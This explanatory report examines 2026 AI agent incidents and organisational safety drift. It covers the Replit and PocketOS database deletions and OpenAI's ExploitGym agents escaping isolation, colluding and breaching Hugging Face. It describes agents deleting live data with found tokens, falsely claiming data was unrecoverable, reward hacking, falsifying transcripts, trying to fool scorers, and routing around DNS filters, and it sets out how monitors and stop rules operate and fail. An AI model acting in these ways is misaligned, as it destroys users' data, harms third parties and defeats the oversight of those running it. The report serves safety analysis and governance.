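Newer models give some reason for optimism. Anthropic commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to try 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each on several models. All 720 attempts failed against each of three Claude models in auto mode, in which an automated check replaces most permission prompts. In bypass mode, the average success rate was 0.09 percent. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded more often, at 5.83 percent under OpenAI's automatic review and 19.03 percent with full access.

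None of the 720 attempts succeeded. If they had all been independent, that result would rule out attack success rates above about 0.4 percent at 95 percent confidence. But they consisted of ten tries at each of 72 scenarios, and tries at the same scenario are much alike. With only 72 independent attempts, the result would rule out only rates above about 4 percent. Trajectory Labs had also optimized the attacks against an older Claude model, and attacks optimized against the newer models might succeed more often.

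### Replit's deleted database

The best-known losses from coding agents involved no attacker. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He described what he wanted in ordinary language and the agent wrote the code. By July 17 he was calling Replit the most addictive app he had used since childhood, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025).

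The next day he reported that the agent had been inventing data and giving false test results, and then that it had deleted his live production database. SaaStr lost records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

The written rule was a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the live system. SaaStr says Lemkin repeated his instructions many times, including eleven warnings in capital letters. But the freeze existed only as text in his conversation with the agent, and nothing in Replit's software blocked forbidden changes. The agent's development work also used the same database as the live application, which SaaStr had never imagined would be the case.

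The agent also told Lemkin that he could not restore the data. He believed this at first, although Replit's documentation described a rollback function that covered databases, as The Stack pointed out. He tried the function and it worked, so the deletion was closer to a near miss than to an irreversible accident. He resumed work with the agent on July 19. On July 20 it broke another freeze within seconds of his complaint that nobody could enforce one, and he still kept using it for a while.

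Lemkin's persistence resembles normalization of deviance in that he kept using a tool whose faults he had just seen. But he never came to consider the faults acceptable. He complained about them publicly and concluded that the service was not ready for commercial use.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and announced automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback and a mode for planning without changing code, according to Fortune (2025). According to Replit's current documentation, the agent's sessions connect to the development database. This protects live data even if the agent ignores an instruction. SaaStr noted that the changes still did not let users enforce a true code freeze.

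### Nine seconds at PocketOS

Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* reports that on April 24, 2026, an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. The agent was part of Cursor, a programming tool, and ran on Claude Opus 4.6. It was working on a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing.

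The agent's login details did not work. It found a token, a kind of digital key, in a file unrelated to its task and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. The volume held the live database and its recent backups. Jer Crane, who founded PocketOS, reports in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the deletion took a single request and nine seconds. He also published the agent's list of the safety rules it had broken.

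The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advises caution because some of the details came from the chatbot. A model's later explanation of its actions may be plausible without giving their real cause. The Verge adds that PocketOS had not realized the token allowed such access, and that the company eventually recovered its data.

TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* criticizes PocketOS for using the agent on live infrastructure instead of keeping it in a test environment. Hackread's account suggests that the separation between the two was less clear at the time, because the agent was working in the test environment but a token let it reach the live one.

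Other reports describe similar losses. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent with access to a production server, and TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* describes an alleged deletion by Claude Code. Such stories show what can happen but not how often, because sessions without losses are rarely reported.

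### How an agent connects separate shortcuts

In Snook's theory, local shortcuts do no harm until a rare event makes separate units depend on one another. At PocketOS, the agent linked several arrangements that had been harmless while separate.

| Arrangement | Harmless as long as |
|---|---|
| PocketOS kept a token for managing web domains in an ordinary file | Nobody used the token for anything else |
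| Railway accepted the same token for deleting storage | Only people who meant to delete something sent such a request |
| Railway stored backups in the same volume as the database | Nothing deleted the whole volume |
| The agent could read files and send requests | It used only the access intended for its task |

Failed logins are much more common than the deep helicopter flight that exposed the shortcuts in Iraq. An agent that responds to a failed login by trying any other keys it can find may connect systems that their owners thought were separate. In a similar case in Anthropic's internal incident log, an agent got a login error and began searching files for other tokens.

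The permission prompts also fit Snook's sequence. Anthropic designed them for the worst case, users found that nearly every request was harmless, and many adopted rules that suited their work better. New colleagues could then inherit those rules through a shared settings file without ever having used the original prompts.

However, neither loss is a clear case of a team gradually ceasing to check its agent and losing data as a result, and nobody has documented such a case. At Replit, the shared database was part of the design, so there was no earlier separation for practice to drift away from. Railway's broad tokens may have been a similar gap. The usage data show people giving up approval prompts, while the two losses show how an agent can cause damage where a barrier is missing. To show that giving up a prompt led to a loss, an investigator would need the team's old settings files, and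 would have to establish that the prompt would have covered the command that destroyed the data and that somebody would have read it.

Most users who turn off permission prompts do so knowingly, through a setting with "dangerously" in its name. Drift better describes what happens to users who leave the prompts on but stop reading them.

### Whether monitoring can replace approval

Anthropic interprets its February data as evidence of a change in how people supervise agents. New users check each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic argues that a legal requirement to approve every action would slow people down without necessarily improving safety, and that users mainly need to be able to intervene when it matters.

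The rise in interruptions modestly supports this reading. The Decoder was more skeptical of the same figures, noting that experienced users grant agents more freedom but do not intervene much more often. Many interruptions also have little to do with safety. Anthropic sampled 500,000 interruptions and found that the most common reason, accounting for 32 percent, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. In another 17 percent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

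Intervention also depends on enough time. A programmer can reject a bad edit an hour later because version control keeps the old code. Nobody watching PocketOS's agent could have been expected to notice the deletion, understand it and stop it within nine seconds. Monitoring can replace approval for changes that are easy to undo, but live data needs a barrier that works before the command runs.

That barrier could be a prompt only before irreversible actions. Anthropic estimated that these made up only 0.8 percent of the actions in its sample of other companies' agents. A tool that could identify them reliably would need to prompt users for only 1 action in 125, and users might read prompts that rare.

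The best evidence that constant prompts were a weak safeguard comes from an Anthropic experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the software replaced one ordinary prompt with a request to approve a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent.

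The testers had no live data of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than people are at work. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions, and reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25 percent more code changes. Still, even if the testers had caught three times as many dangerous commands as the 13.6 percent they did catch, they would have missed most of them.

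Human review added little to the automated check. The testers rejected only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed. If human and automated mistakes had been independent, they would have caught about 16. Requiring both checks would have raised the share of commands blocked from 89.0 to 89.6 percent, but a person would have had to answer every prompt.

In auto mode, a separate model examines actions that could do real damage. This model sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to approve something dangerous. Auto mode also ignores broad allow-rules that would let commands skip the check. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. Anthropic began making auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers on August 14, 2026.

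The automated check did worse in an earlier test on real mistakes. Anthropic collected 52 cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee had authorized, and the check missed 17 percent of them. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. Anthropic acknowledged that auto mode was arguably a step backward for anyone who did review every action carefully.

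Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 percent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 percent of the auto mode sessions. This does not establish which mode is safer, because people may choose manual approval for riskier work, and the safety systems may flag sessions in one mode more often. For example, if they flagged auto mode sessions three times as often as manually approved ones, serious harm would be slightly more common in auto mode across all sessions.

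Users may also respond to the added safety by giving agents longer and less supervised work, much as Rasmussen expected people to take more risks when they had protective devices. In the experiment, testers let through 910 dangerous commands and auto mode let through 116. An agent would therefore have to attempt nearly eight times as many dangerous commands before auto mode let through as many as the testers did. That leaves considerable room for more ambitious use, but one missed command can still delete a company's data. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

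## OpenAI's missed warnings before the July 2026 Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. OpenAI both built the models and ran them, so it controlled the test environment, the monitoring and the decision to stop. Some of its staff had seen signs of trouble more than six weeks before the breach.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone in an isolated environment without internet access. But agents left the environment, exchanged messages without permission and attacked Hugging Face's systems. Most of these agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

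### Who knew what, and when

Nearly everything publicly known about OpenAI's decisions comes from the company itself, mainly from a technical report and its summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew | Who could have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training exchanged messages and reached the internet without permission | An internal team that saw some of this | Unclear |
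| June 27 | A security tool flagged suspicious activity during an ExploitGym run | On-call responders, who traced it to the agents and their message board | The on-call staff, who advised that the run did not have to stop |
| July 5 | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of a shared internal service | The leaders of incident response, who did not know about the message board or did not see its importance | The same leaders, who took the service offline |
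| July 7 | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations in the repaired environment | The staff who had made the repairs | Whoever approved the restart |
| July 11 to 13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Apparently nobody at OpenAI | Anyone with authority over the run, if they had known |
| July 19 and 20 | A security alert led OpenAI to the agents and then to their role in the breach | Responders, then executives | Responders, who began stopping the runs on July 19 |

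OpenAI has not said which team noticed the agents' behavior in May or whom that team told. On June 27, two weeks before the breach, responders linked the suspicious activity to the message board. Yet eight days later the leaders handling the outage did not understand what the board was, so the information apparently was not passed on even within OpenAI's security response.

Those leaders treated the July 5 incident mainly as a fault in the shared service. Their staff removed exposed login details, blocked the known weaknesses and rebuilt the service, which also happened to erase the agents' messages. Agents regained internet access within about a day of the restart, and by the evening of July 8 they had a new message board.

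Hugging Face announced on July 16 that it had been hacked. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. The alert on July 19 concerned agents' activity inside OpenAI's systems, not the attack on Hugging Face. Responders linked the two on July 20, when they found Hugging Face login details among files the agents had saved, and OpenAI disclosed its role the next day. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had not known about the breach for a week.

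OpenAI's two accounts, published on the same day, differ slightly on how serious the missed warnings were. The company writes in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response," and in the summary that they "should have."

### Why three warnings did not add up to one

Splitting the warnings among different people made each look less serious. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a responder initially sees a 10 percent chance that the test environment has a dangerous gap, and that each warning is three times as likely to appear if the gap exists as if it doesn't. One warning would raise the responder's estimate to 25 percent, and three independent warnings would raise it to 75 percent. Three groups that each had one warning could therefore all decide to carry on, when a single group with all three would have stopped.

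The June alert was also hard to interpret, because agents in a hacking test are supposed to attack something. Responders may have seen the activity as an odd but harmless way of doing the task. OpenAI has not published the on-call staff's reasons for letting the run continue.

The restart on July 7 is harder to excuse. By then responders knew that agents had taken control of a service outside their assigned task, which was strong evidence even without the earlier warnings. Fixing the weaknesses the agents had used was necessary, but the agents had shown they could find new ones. A longer pause would have delayed OpenAI's research but would not have taken any product away from customers.

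OpenAI's plans for improvement suggest that unclear authority was part of the problem. The company says it will specify which teams must respond to misaligned behavior and who can stop a run or approve its restart. If these rules were unclear in May, the team that saw the first signs may not have known whether it could stop a run. Under OpenAI's new stop rules, responders are also expected to pause a run after the most severe alerts unless they can quickly show that the alert is false. In June, the default was to continue the run unless somebody found a reason to stop it.

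### Weaker safeguards inside the company

When customers use OpenAI's models, filters block dangerous cybersecurity requests, agents have standing instructions to stay within bounds, and another model can review risky actions before they happen. OpenAI did not apply these safeguards to the ExploitGym runs because it wanted to measure the most its models could do.

That is a good reason to turn off the filters, which would have blocked the test itself, but not to leave out monitoring. A monitor can read an agent's reasoning and alert staff without changing the agent's score. OpenAI already used such monitors on many of its training runs and on most of its staff's use of coding agents, but had not extended them to these evaluations.

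According to OpenAI, the monitoring system it was using by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI had improved the monitors' ability to spot this kind of behavior after studying the incident. The alert would also have helped only if somebody had acted on it, and the run had continued after the security tool raised an alert two weeks before the breach.

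OpenAI also tested the effect of the missing instructions. In preliminary experiments, the instructions and software that it uses for customers reduced the models' tendency to compromise computer systems during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100, though OpenAI says only that they "can" have this effect. If about 700 agents took part in the attack, as outside investigators estimated, a hundredfold reduction would leave about seven. The real number could be lower, because many agents joined only after reading other agents' messages, but even one agent with the right access can be enough for a breach.

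Weaker safeguards for internal use are risky because a company's most capable models are usually the ones it has not released. A safety review tied to public release would not have covered the research model that led the attack. OpenAI now requires reasoning monitors for training and evaluations that involve both tools and a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, whether or not it plans to release the model.

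Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in the weeks after the breach, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had also hacked real systems during tests before release. This makes it less likely that the breach came only from unusual carelessness at OpenAI, but it does not explain why OpenAI's staff let the runs continue after seeing the warnings.

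### How misbehavior grew during training

After the breach, OpenAI reviewed the research model's training and found that agents had increasingly cheated on their tasks and probed parts of the computer system they had no reason to touch. The overall rate of unauthorized communication between agents stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data, rose sharply.

Training had reinforced some of this behavior. Some tasks were impossible to do as intended because a file was missing or a tool did not work. An agent that completed such a task using a forbidden workaround could receive a high score. In one case, an agent that was supposed to recreate a program obtained the original, copied it and earned a reward.

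OpenAI had also trained the model to be persistent and to work with other agents, both of which are useful on long tasks. But OpenAI believes the agents' unauthorized message boards grew out of their training in authorized teamwork, and it found that agents turned to riskier methods the longer they worked.

ExploitGym was a particularly bad environment for such a model. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of those may have been impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

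The clearest gradual change in this case is that misbehavior grew during training. This resembles the sycophantic update to GPT-4o, in which OpenAI's rewards made the model more flattering, though nobody had chosen that result. Users noticed ChatGPT's flattery within days, but OpenAI measured the change in the research model only after the breach. The published figures cover parts of individual training runs, so they do not show whether this model behaved worse than earlier ones.

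### What the outside investigators could examine

OpenAI invited METR, which had tested some of OpenAI's earlier models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, to study the agents' behavior. Three people worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents had joined the attack.

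The investigators also concluded that agents had already found a way to produce the expected answers, and mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Most reports had instead described the attack as an attempt to steal the test answers. OpenAI had never put in place the check that the agents were trying to get past, so the attack did not improve their scores.

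The three investigators received about 1,300 very long transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, far too many to read themselves. Even if all three had read for ten hours a day, they would have had about eight minutes for each transcript. They therefore gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. According to Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, some of these agents ran on Sol, one of the models under investigation.

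Some of the evidence was unreliable because agents had falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts the investigators evaluated. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its own graders and monitors use.

OpenAI also set the limits of the investigation. It chose the period from June 26 to July 13, and the investigators looked almost entirely at July 7 onward. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) notes that this left out most of the warnings that began in May. The investigators did not examine OpenAI's safeguards, its response to the breach or its plans for improvement. Jackson and Ford add that they never had access to the research model that powered 95 percent of the agents, and that their understanding changed greatly when OpenAI gave them a fuller set of data on their last visit.

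OpenAI could remove nonpublic information from the investigators' report, but the investigators say they disclosed any removal that was important to their conclusions. They took no payment for the work, though they used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They also acknowledge that a concern about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of their decisions about the text.

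The investigation is therefore good evidence of what the agents did in one week of July, but not of why people at OpenAI let the runs continue. Finding out why would require internal messages, on-call notes and interviews with the staff involved, which government investigators may be able to demand. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) lists inquiries by a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general.

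### Whether a safety standard eroded

OpenAI's standard for isolation prohibited both internet access and contact between agents in many of the training runs and in ExploitGym. Agents broke these limits in May, June and July, and each time OpenAI either let the work continue or soon restarted it.

No equivalent standard existed for monitoring the reasoning of agents in these evaluations. According to OpenAI, it had not yet extended that safeguard to them. Unless OpenAI once monitored such tests and later stopped, the lack of monitoring was a gap in the original design, like the database that Replit's agent shared with a customer's live application.

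OpenAI's safety framework might also have applied. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026) quotes critics who thought the models had reached the framework's "Critical" level. The founder of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, based this on "a plain reading" of the policy. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions about it. If the critics are right, OpenAI had a written standard for models this capable but had not recognized that its models met it.

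Vaughan's normalization of deviance explains part of what happened to the isolation standard. Staff saw agents break a limit, nothing terrible followed, and the work went on. But normalization depends on people remembering earlier violations and becoming more comfortable with them, and the leaders who dealt with the July outage apparently did not know enough about the earlier violations for that to happen. The explanation would be much more convincing with evidence that the June responders let the run continue because similar behavior had been harmless in May.

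Structural secrecy, another part of Vaughan's theory, fits better. One team saw the behavior in May, on-call staff saw it in June, and the leaders in July did not know what it meant. OpenAI has not reported that anyone deliberately hid the information. It also acknowledges that such behavior did not fit neatly into its categories of safety and security incidents, and that responding could require expertise from several teams. For example, a security engineer might see the behavior as a weakness to repair, and an alignment researcher might see it as a model ignoring its limits.

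Snook's practical drift explains why the isolation failed so suddenly. The agents were supposed to be separate, so a weakness in one agent's environment should have mattered little to the others. Once they could communicate, each could use what the others had found, and hundreds of separate tests became a joint operation. But here the agents, more than the staff, departed from the rules, and many of the staff probably still believed the agents were following them.

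Rasmussen's migration model fits best if the boundary of safe performance moved. OpenAI says its controls balanced security and usefulness based on its understanding of the threat at the time. An environment that was adequate for earlier models was unsafe for one that was more persistent and better at working with other agents. OpenAI could therefore have moved closer to an accident without loosening any controls.

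The evidence for production pressure is thin. OpenAI resumed the evaluations, which included GPT-5.6 Sol, on July 7 and released GPT-5.6 to the public two days later, but nobody has shown that the release date influenced the decision to resume. OpenAI also stopped work for safety reasons in at least one similar case. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s maths-cracking AI kept escaping its sandbox, so it pulled the plug* reports that the company paused another internal model that had repeatedly left its isolated environment, and returned it to use after fixing the problem.

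### "Rogue" agents and management decisions

Nguyen and colleagues argue that calling the agents "rogue" or "misaligned" hides people's decisions. OpenAI's managers chose the goals, the safeguards and the rules for the test environment, and staff let the work continue after each warning. Nguyen and colleagues count 64 days from the first observation in May to July 29, when OpenAI shut down the last running copy of the research model's family. They see no evidence that the agents were uncontrollable. Their list of failures makes the June warning look clearer than it was, because it dates the figures of 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages to June 27, although investigators counted them in July.

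Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, said OpenAI had neglected basic engineering practices that could have prevented the breach, in an interview described in AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*. She argued that describing the models as "rogue" lets the company avoid responsibility while making them look extremely powerful. Klonick (2026) argues in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* that such self-serving hype pushes regulators toward the wrong remedies.

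California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, accusing it of knowingly developing advanced models without necessary safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said OpenAI's poor security practices made the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appeared to single it out over a challenge that every major AI company had identified.

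If California proves that managers knew these tests were dangerous and went ahead without adequate safeguards, drift would be a poor explanation for their decision. The public evidence shows that some staff knew about some of the warnings, but not that the people who approved the restart knew about all of them or expected the agents to attack another company.

The argument about management is strongest for the decisions to continue the runs. People at OpenAI could have stopped them in June or kept them stopped in July, whatever made the agents misbehave. Whether to monitor these tests was also a choice, since OpenAI could have extended its existing monitors to them.

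But the models' conduct was a cause too. OpenAI concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. Wijk and colleagues found that more than 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main attack quickly joined in. The agents' written reasoning often described the attack as unethical and outside their task. A few agents refused to take part, and some tried to stop others from moving private data. These agents had the same opportunity and the same weak safeguards as the rest, so weak safeguards alone do not explain why the others joined in.

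The research model powered 95 percent of the agents in the attack. This figure does not show how much more likely the model was to misbehave than GPT-5.6 Sol, because it also depends on how many agents OpenAI started with each model. A fair comparison would give both models the same tasks, time and access to other agents' messages.

OpenAI is still responsible for what its models did, because it designed the training that rewarded agents for getting around broken tasks and decided how closely to watch the results. The breach probably required both the agents' bad behavior and the company's failure to act on warnings. Agents that stopped when a task was impossible would have had no reason to attack Hugging Face, and staff could have prevented the attack by stopping the run in June.

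## Cases in which safeguards were tightened, and what keeps a margin in place

OpenAI paused some of its training in response to the Hugging Face breach. Anthropic and Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, also made sacrifices for safety in 2026. Rasmussen's migration model allows for such decisions, while an account in which safety only erodes does not predict them. In the model, they act as a counter-gradient, a pressure away from the boundary that fades when people stop applying it.

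### OpenAI's two training pauses

Right after the breach, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then decided workload by workload what could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it meant to release next, a step it announced in August. Its largest planned training run was still on hold at the end of that month.

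Test results led to a further slowdown. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that on August 7, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability, and that its safety framework required it to slow development until it had suitable safeguards. OpenAI said Astra had played no part in the breach, so the company acted before this model had done any known harm. But OpenAI had discovered its own role in the breach only 18 days earlier, so a relaxed response would have been hard to defend, and the company might have been less strict in a year without such an incident.

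The new safeguards failed on September 20. An agent in training was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the service that translates web addresses into the numbers computers use, and sent questions through it to a public chatbot. According to *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026), this was the first unauthorized internet access OpenAI had reported since its August improvements.

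OpenAI stopped the run and then paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It resumed about four weeks later, after barring internet access for this training, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

The two pauses took up about six of the 14 weeks after OpenAI discovered its role in the breach. The company said they came at great cost and delay to its research. The pauses did less harm to its current business, because ChatGPT stayed available and OpenAI released Astra between them.

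The September escape looks more like the result of an incomplete repair than of drift, since there is no sign that OpenAI had closed the DNS gap in August and later let it reopen. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company expects to "hit pause" again as AI develops. Further pauses would make sense if each new model can find gaps that earlier models missed.

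### The 30-minute stop rule

OpenAI's new monitoring system uses detectors that inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. The system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something concerning. If it finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

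The rule puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, the reverse of what happened on the night before the *Challenger* launch. But it is slow for an automated hazard. It allows an agent to keep working for an hour after the first detection, and the agent at PocketOS deleted a database in nine seconds.

On September 20, the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the automatic shutdown then failed and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. If the 30-minute rule applied to this alert, the staff missed the deadline by about two hours. They may have assumed that the shutdown had worked, much as units in Iraq assumed that other units were following the rules, though this is only a guess.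 A drill could have revealed the broken shutdown before a real escape.

False alarms could lead responders to stop following the rule. If 99 of every 100 severe alerts were false, a responder who dismissed them all would be right 99 percent of the time. That responder would soon resemble the testers who approved dangerous commands after seeing dozens of harmless ones. OpenAI could measure this by mixing staged violations with the real alerts and counting how often responders pause the run.

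The monitors can also weaken even when the staff stay alert. They rely partly on a model's written reasoning, and Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) points out that this reasoning does not always reflect the model's real goals. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had designed its training to make models less likely to conceal their goals.

Monitoring also uses computing power for as long as it runs. OpenAI estimates that it adds roughly 20 percent to the computing used by the monitored models. A company that switched it off could therefore run about a fifth more agents on the same machines, so companies will be tempted to cut back on monitoring whenever computing is short.

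### Anthropic's search for escapes and its limits on access

After OpenAI disclosed the breach, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its cybersecurity evaluations and reported three escapes from test environments. According to Beijing Business Today's *OpenAI Again Pauses Frontier Model Training* (2026), an outside testing partner's network isolation was misconfigured, and two affected companies noticed nothing until Anthropic told them. Anthropic then moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work, froze the settings of some training environments and paused nonessential training.

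Rasmussen recommended this kind of search for latent errors. Someone who read a random sample of 500 runs would have had only about a 1 percent chance of seeing any of the three escapes.

In October, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, mostly by working around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

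The suspension makes tests safer but less realistic, and a model that detects it is in a simulation may behave differently. Researchers will therefore have good reasons to ask for exceptions, and each may look justified on its own. Counting the exceptions would be a simple way to tell whether the safeguard was weakening.

Anthropic also limits who can use its strongest model for hacking. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of one model, released in November. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while organizations in cybersecurity or biomedical research have to apply for Mythos. Anthropic restricts access because of what the model can do, and it loses customers who want the less restricted version. The restriction could weaken if Anthropic gradually relaxed its criteria for approving applicants.

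### Waymo's halt to freeway rides

California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on November 11, 2026. Several cars had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). It continued to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

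California could act on the hazard of Waymo's cars on closed freeways without having to show that the cars were dangerous in general. By Waymo's own analysis, its cars had been in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles, but most of those miles may provide little evidence of how the cars handle a closed freeway.

### Tightening before and after harm

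| Measure in 2026 | What prompted it | Known harm by then | Who imposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's first training pause | Hugging Face breach | Agents had broken into another company's systems | OpenAI |
| Slower development of Astra | Results of hacking tests | None from Astra | OpenAI, under its own framework |
| OpenAI's second training pause | Agent's use of a public chatbot | None reported from this escape | OpenAI |
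| Anthropic's suspension of internet access | Unintended actions on real websites | Minimal, according to Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Limited access to Mythos | The model's abilities | Earlier Claude models had broken into real systems | Anthropic |
| Halt to Waymo's freeway rides | Cars in a construction closure | No injuries, according to Waymo | California, then Waymo nationwide |

Every measure followed an incident, though not always one that involved the same model. Most of the incidents were closer to near misses than to irreversible accidents, so the companies did not wait for a disaster. But only the measures on Astra and Mythos were mainly a response to a model's abilities, and both came after the breach had alarmed the industry. Rasmussen's model predicts a sudden move away from danger after a painful, well-publicized event, so these cases do not contradict it.

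These measures are all too new to show whether the counter-gradient will weaken as memories of the breach fade. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) still listed isolated test environments and close monitoring among the company's safeguards, but the list does not show how strictly staff apply them.

Rasmussen's effort gradient would probably weaken the 30-minute stop rule first, because the rule depends on staff making an effort every time an alert arrives. A ban on internet access, by contrast, stays in force until someone lifts it or grants an exception. OpenAI could make any weakening visible by publishing the time from alert to pause and the share of runs it monitors.

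Lawmakers and technical experts have urged AI companies to slow down, but in September President Donald Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes." A joint slowdown also carries legal risk. TechSpot reports that Sam Altman's support for Dario Amodei's call to slow development helped prompt an antitrust lawsuit. A company that fears such lawsuits may prefer to pause alone and risk falling behind competitors that don't.

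### A body that can stop a release

A safety body with its own authority mainly counters production pressure. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can only make recommendations, according to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. Barkett and colleagues propose a stronger safety organization, which could delay or halt a release and which the managers who want to ship it could not overrule. Staff could also file formal objections, which managers would have to answer in writing.

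NASA's safety staff lacked independence before both shuttle accidents. California's order to Waymo shows the advantage of an outside regulator, which loses no revenue when it stops a service.

The body would also need power over training and internal tests, where the Hugging Face breach began. Even then, staff could fail to ask for approval, as Microsoft did before its GPT-4 test in India. A technical lock that prevented a run from starting without approval would be harder to skip than a written rule.

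The body could weaken less visibly if executives cut its budget or appointed people unlikely to object. A record of how often it stopped something and how often someone overruled it would help outsiders notice. A year without a stop could mean that the models were safe or that the body had become timid, so its reasons for approving releases matter too.

Two members of the US Congress have proposed giving the government emergency powers of this kind. Their AI Kill Switch Act would also require developers of certain powerful systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down those systems, according to Buie-Moltz in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance*. OpenAI already had an automatic shutdown in September, and it failed, so a law would need to require developers to test their shutdown regularly as well as have one.

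### Fresh evidence of safety at each stage

Barkett and colleagues want companies to produce new evidence of safety for each more capable generation of models, rather than rely on the safety record of earlier ones. This would counter the false confidence that comes from past success. OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, that such documentation should be a condition for continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. Its long-term goal is a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the risk is acceptable.

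The September escape shows how a safety case can help even when it is wrong. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI's safety case assumed the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The model did reach the internet, and monitoring detected it. Because OpenAI had stated both assumptions, the alert showed that its argument for continuing the run no longer worked. This is close to the warning system Rasmussen imagined for power plants.

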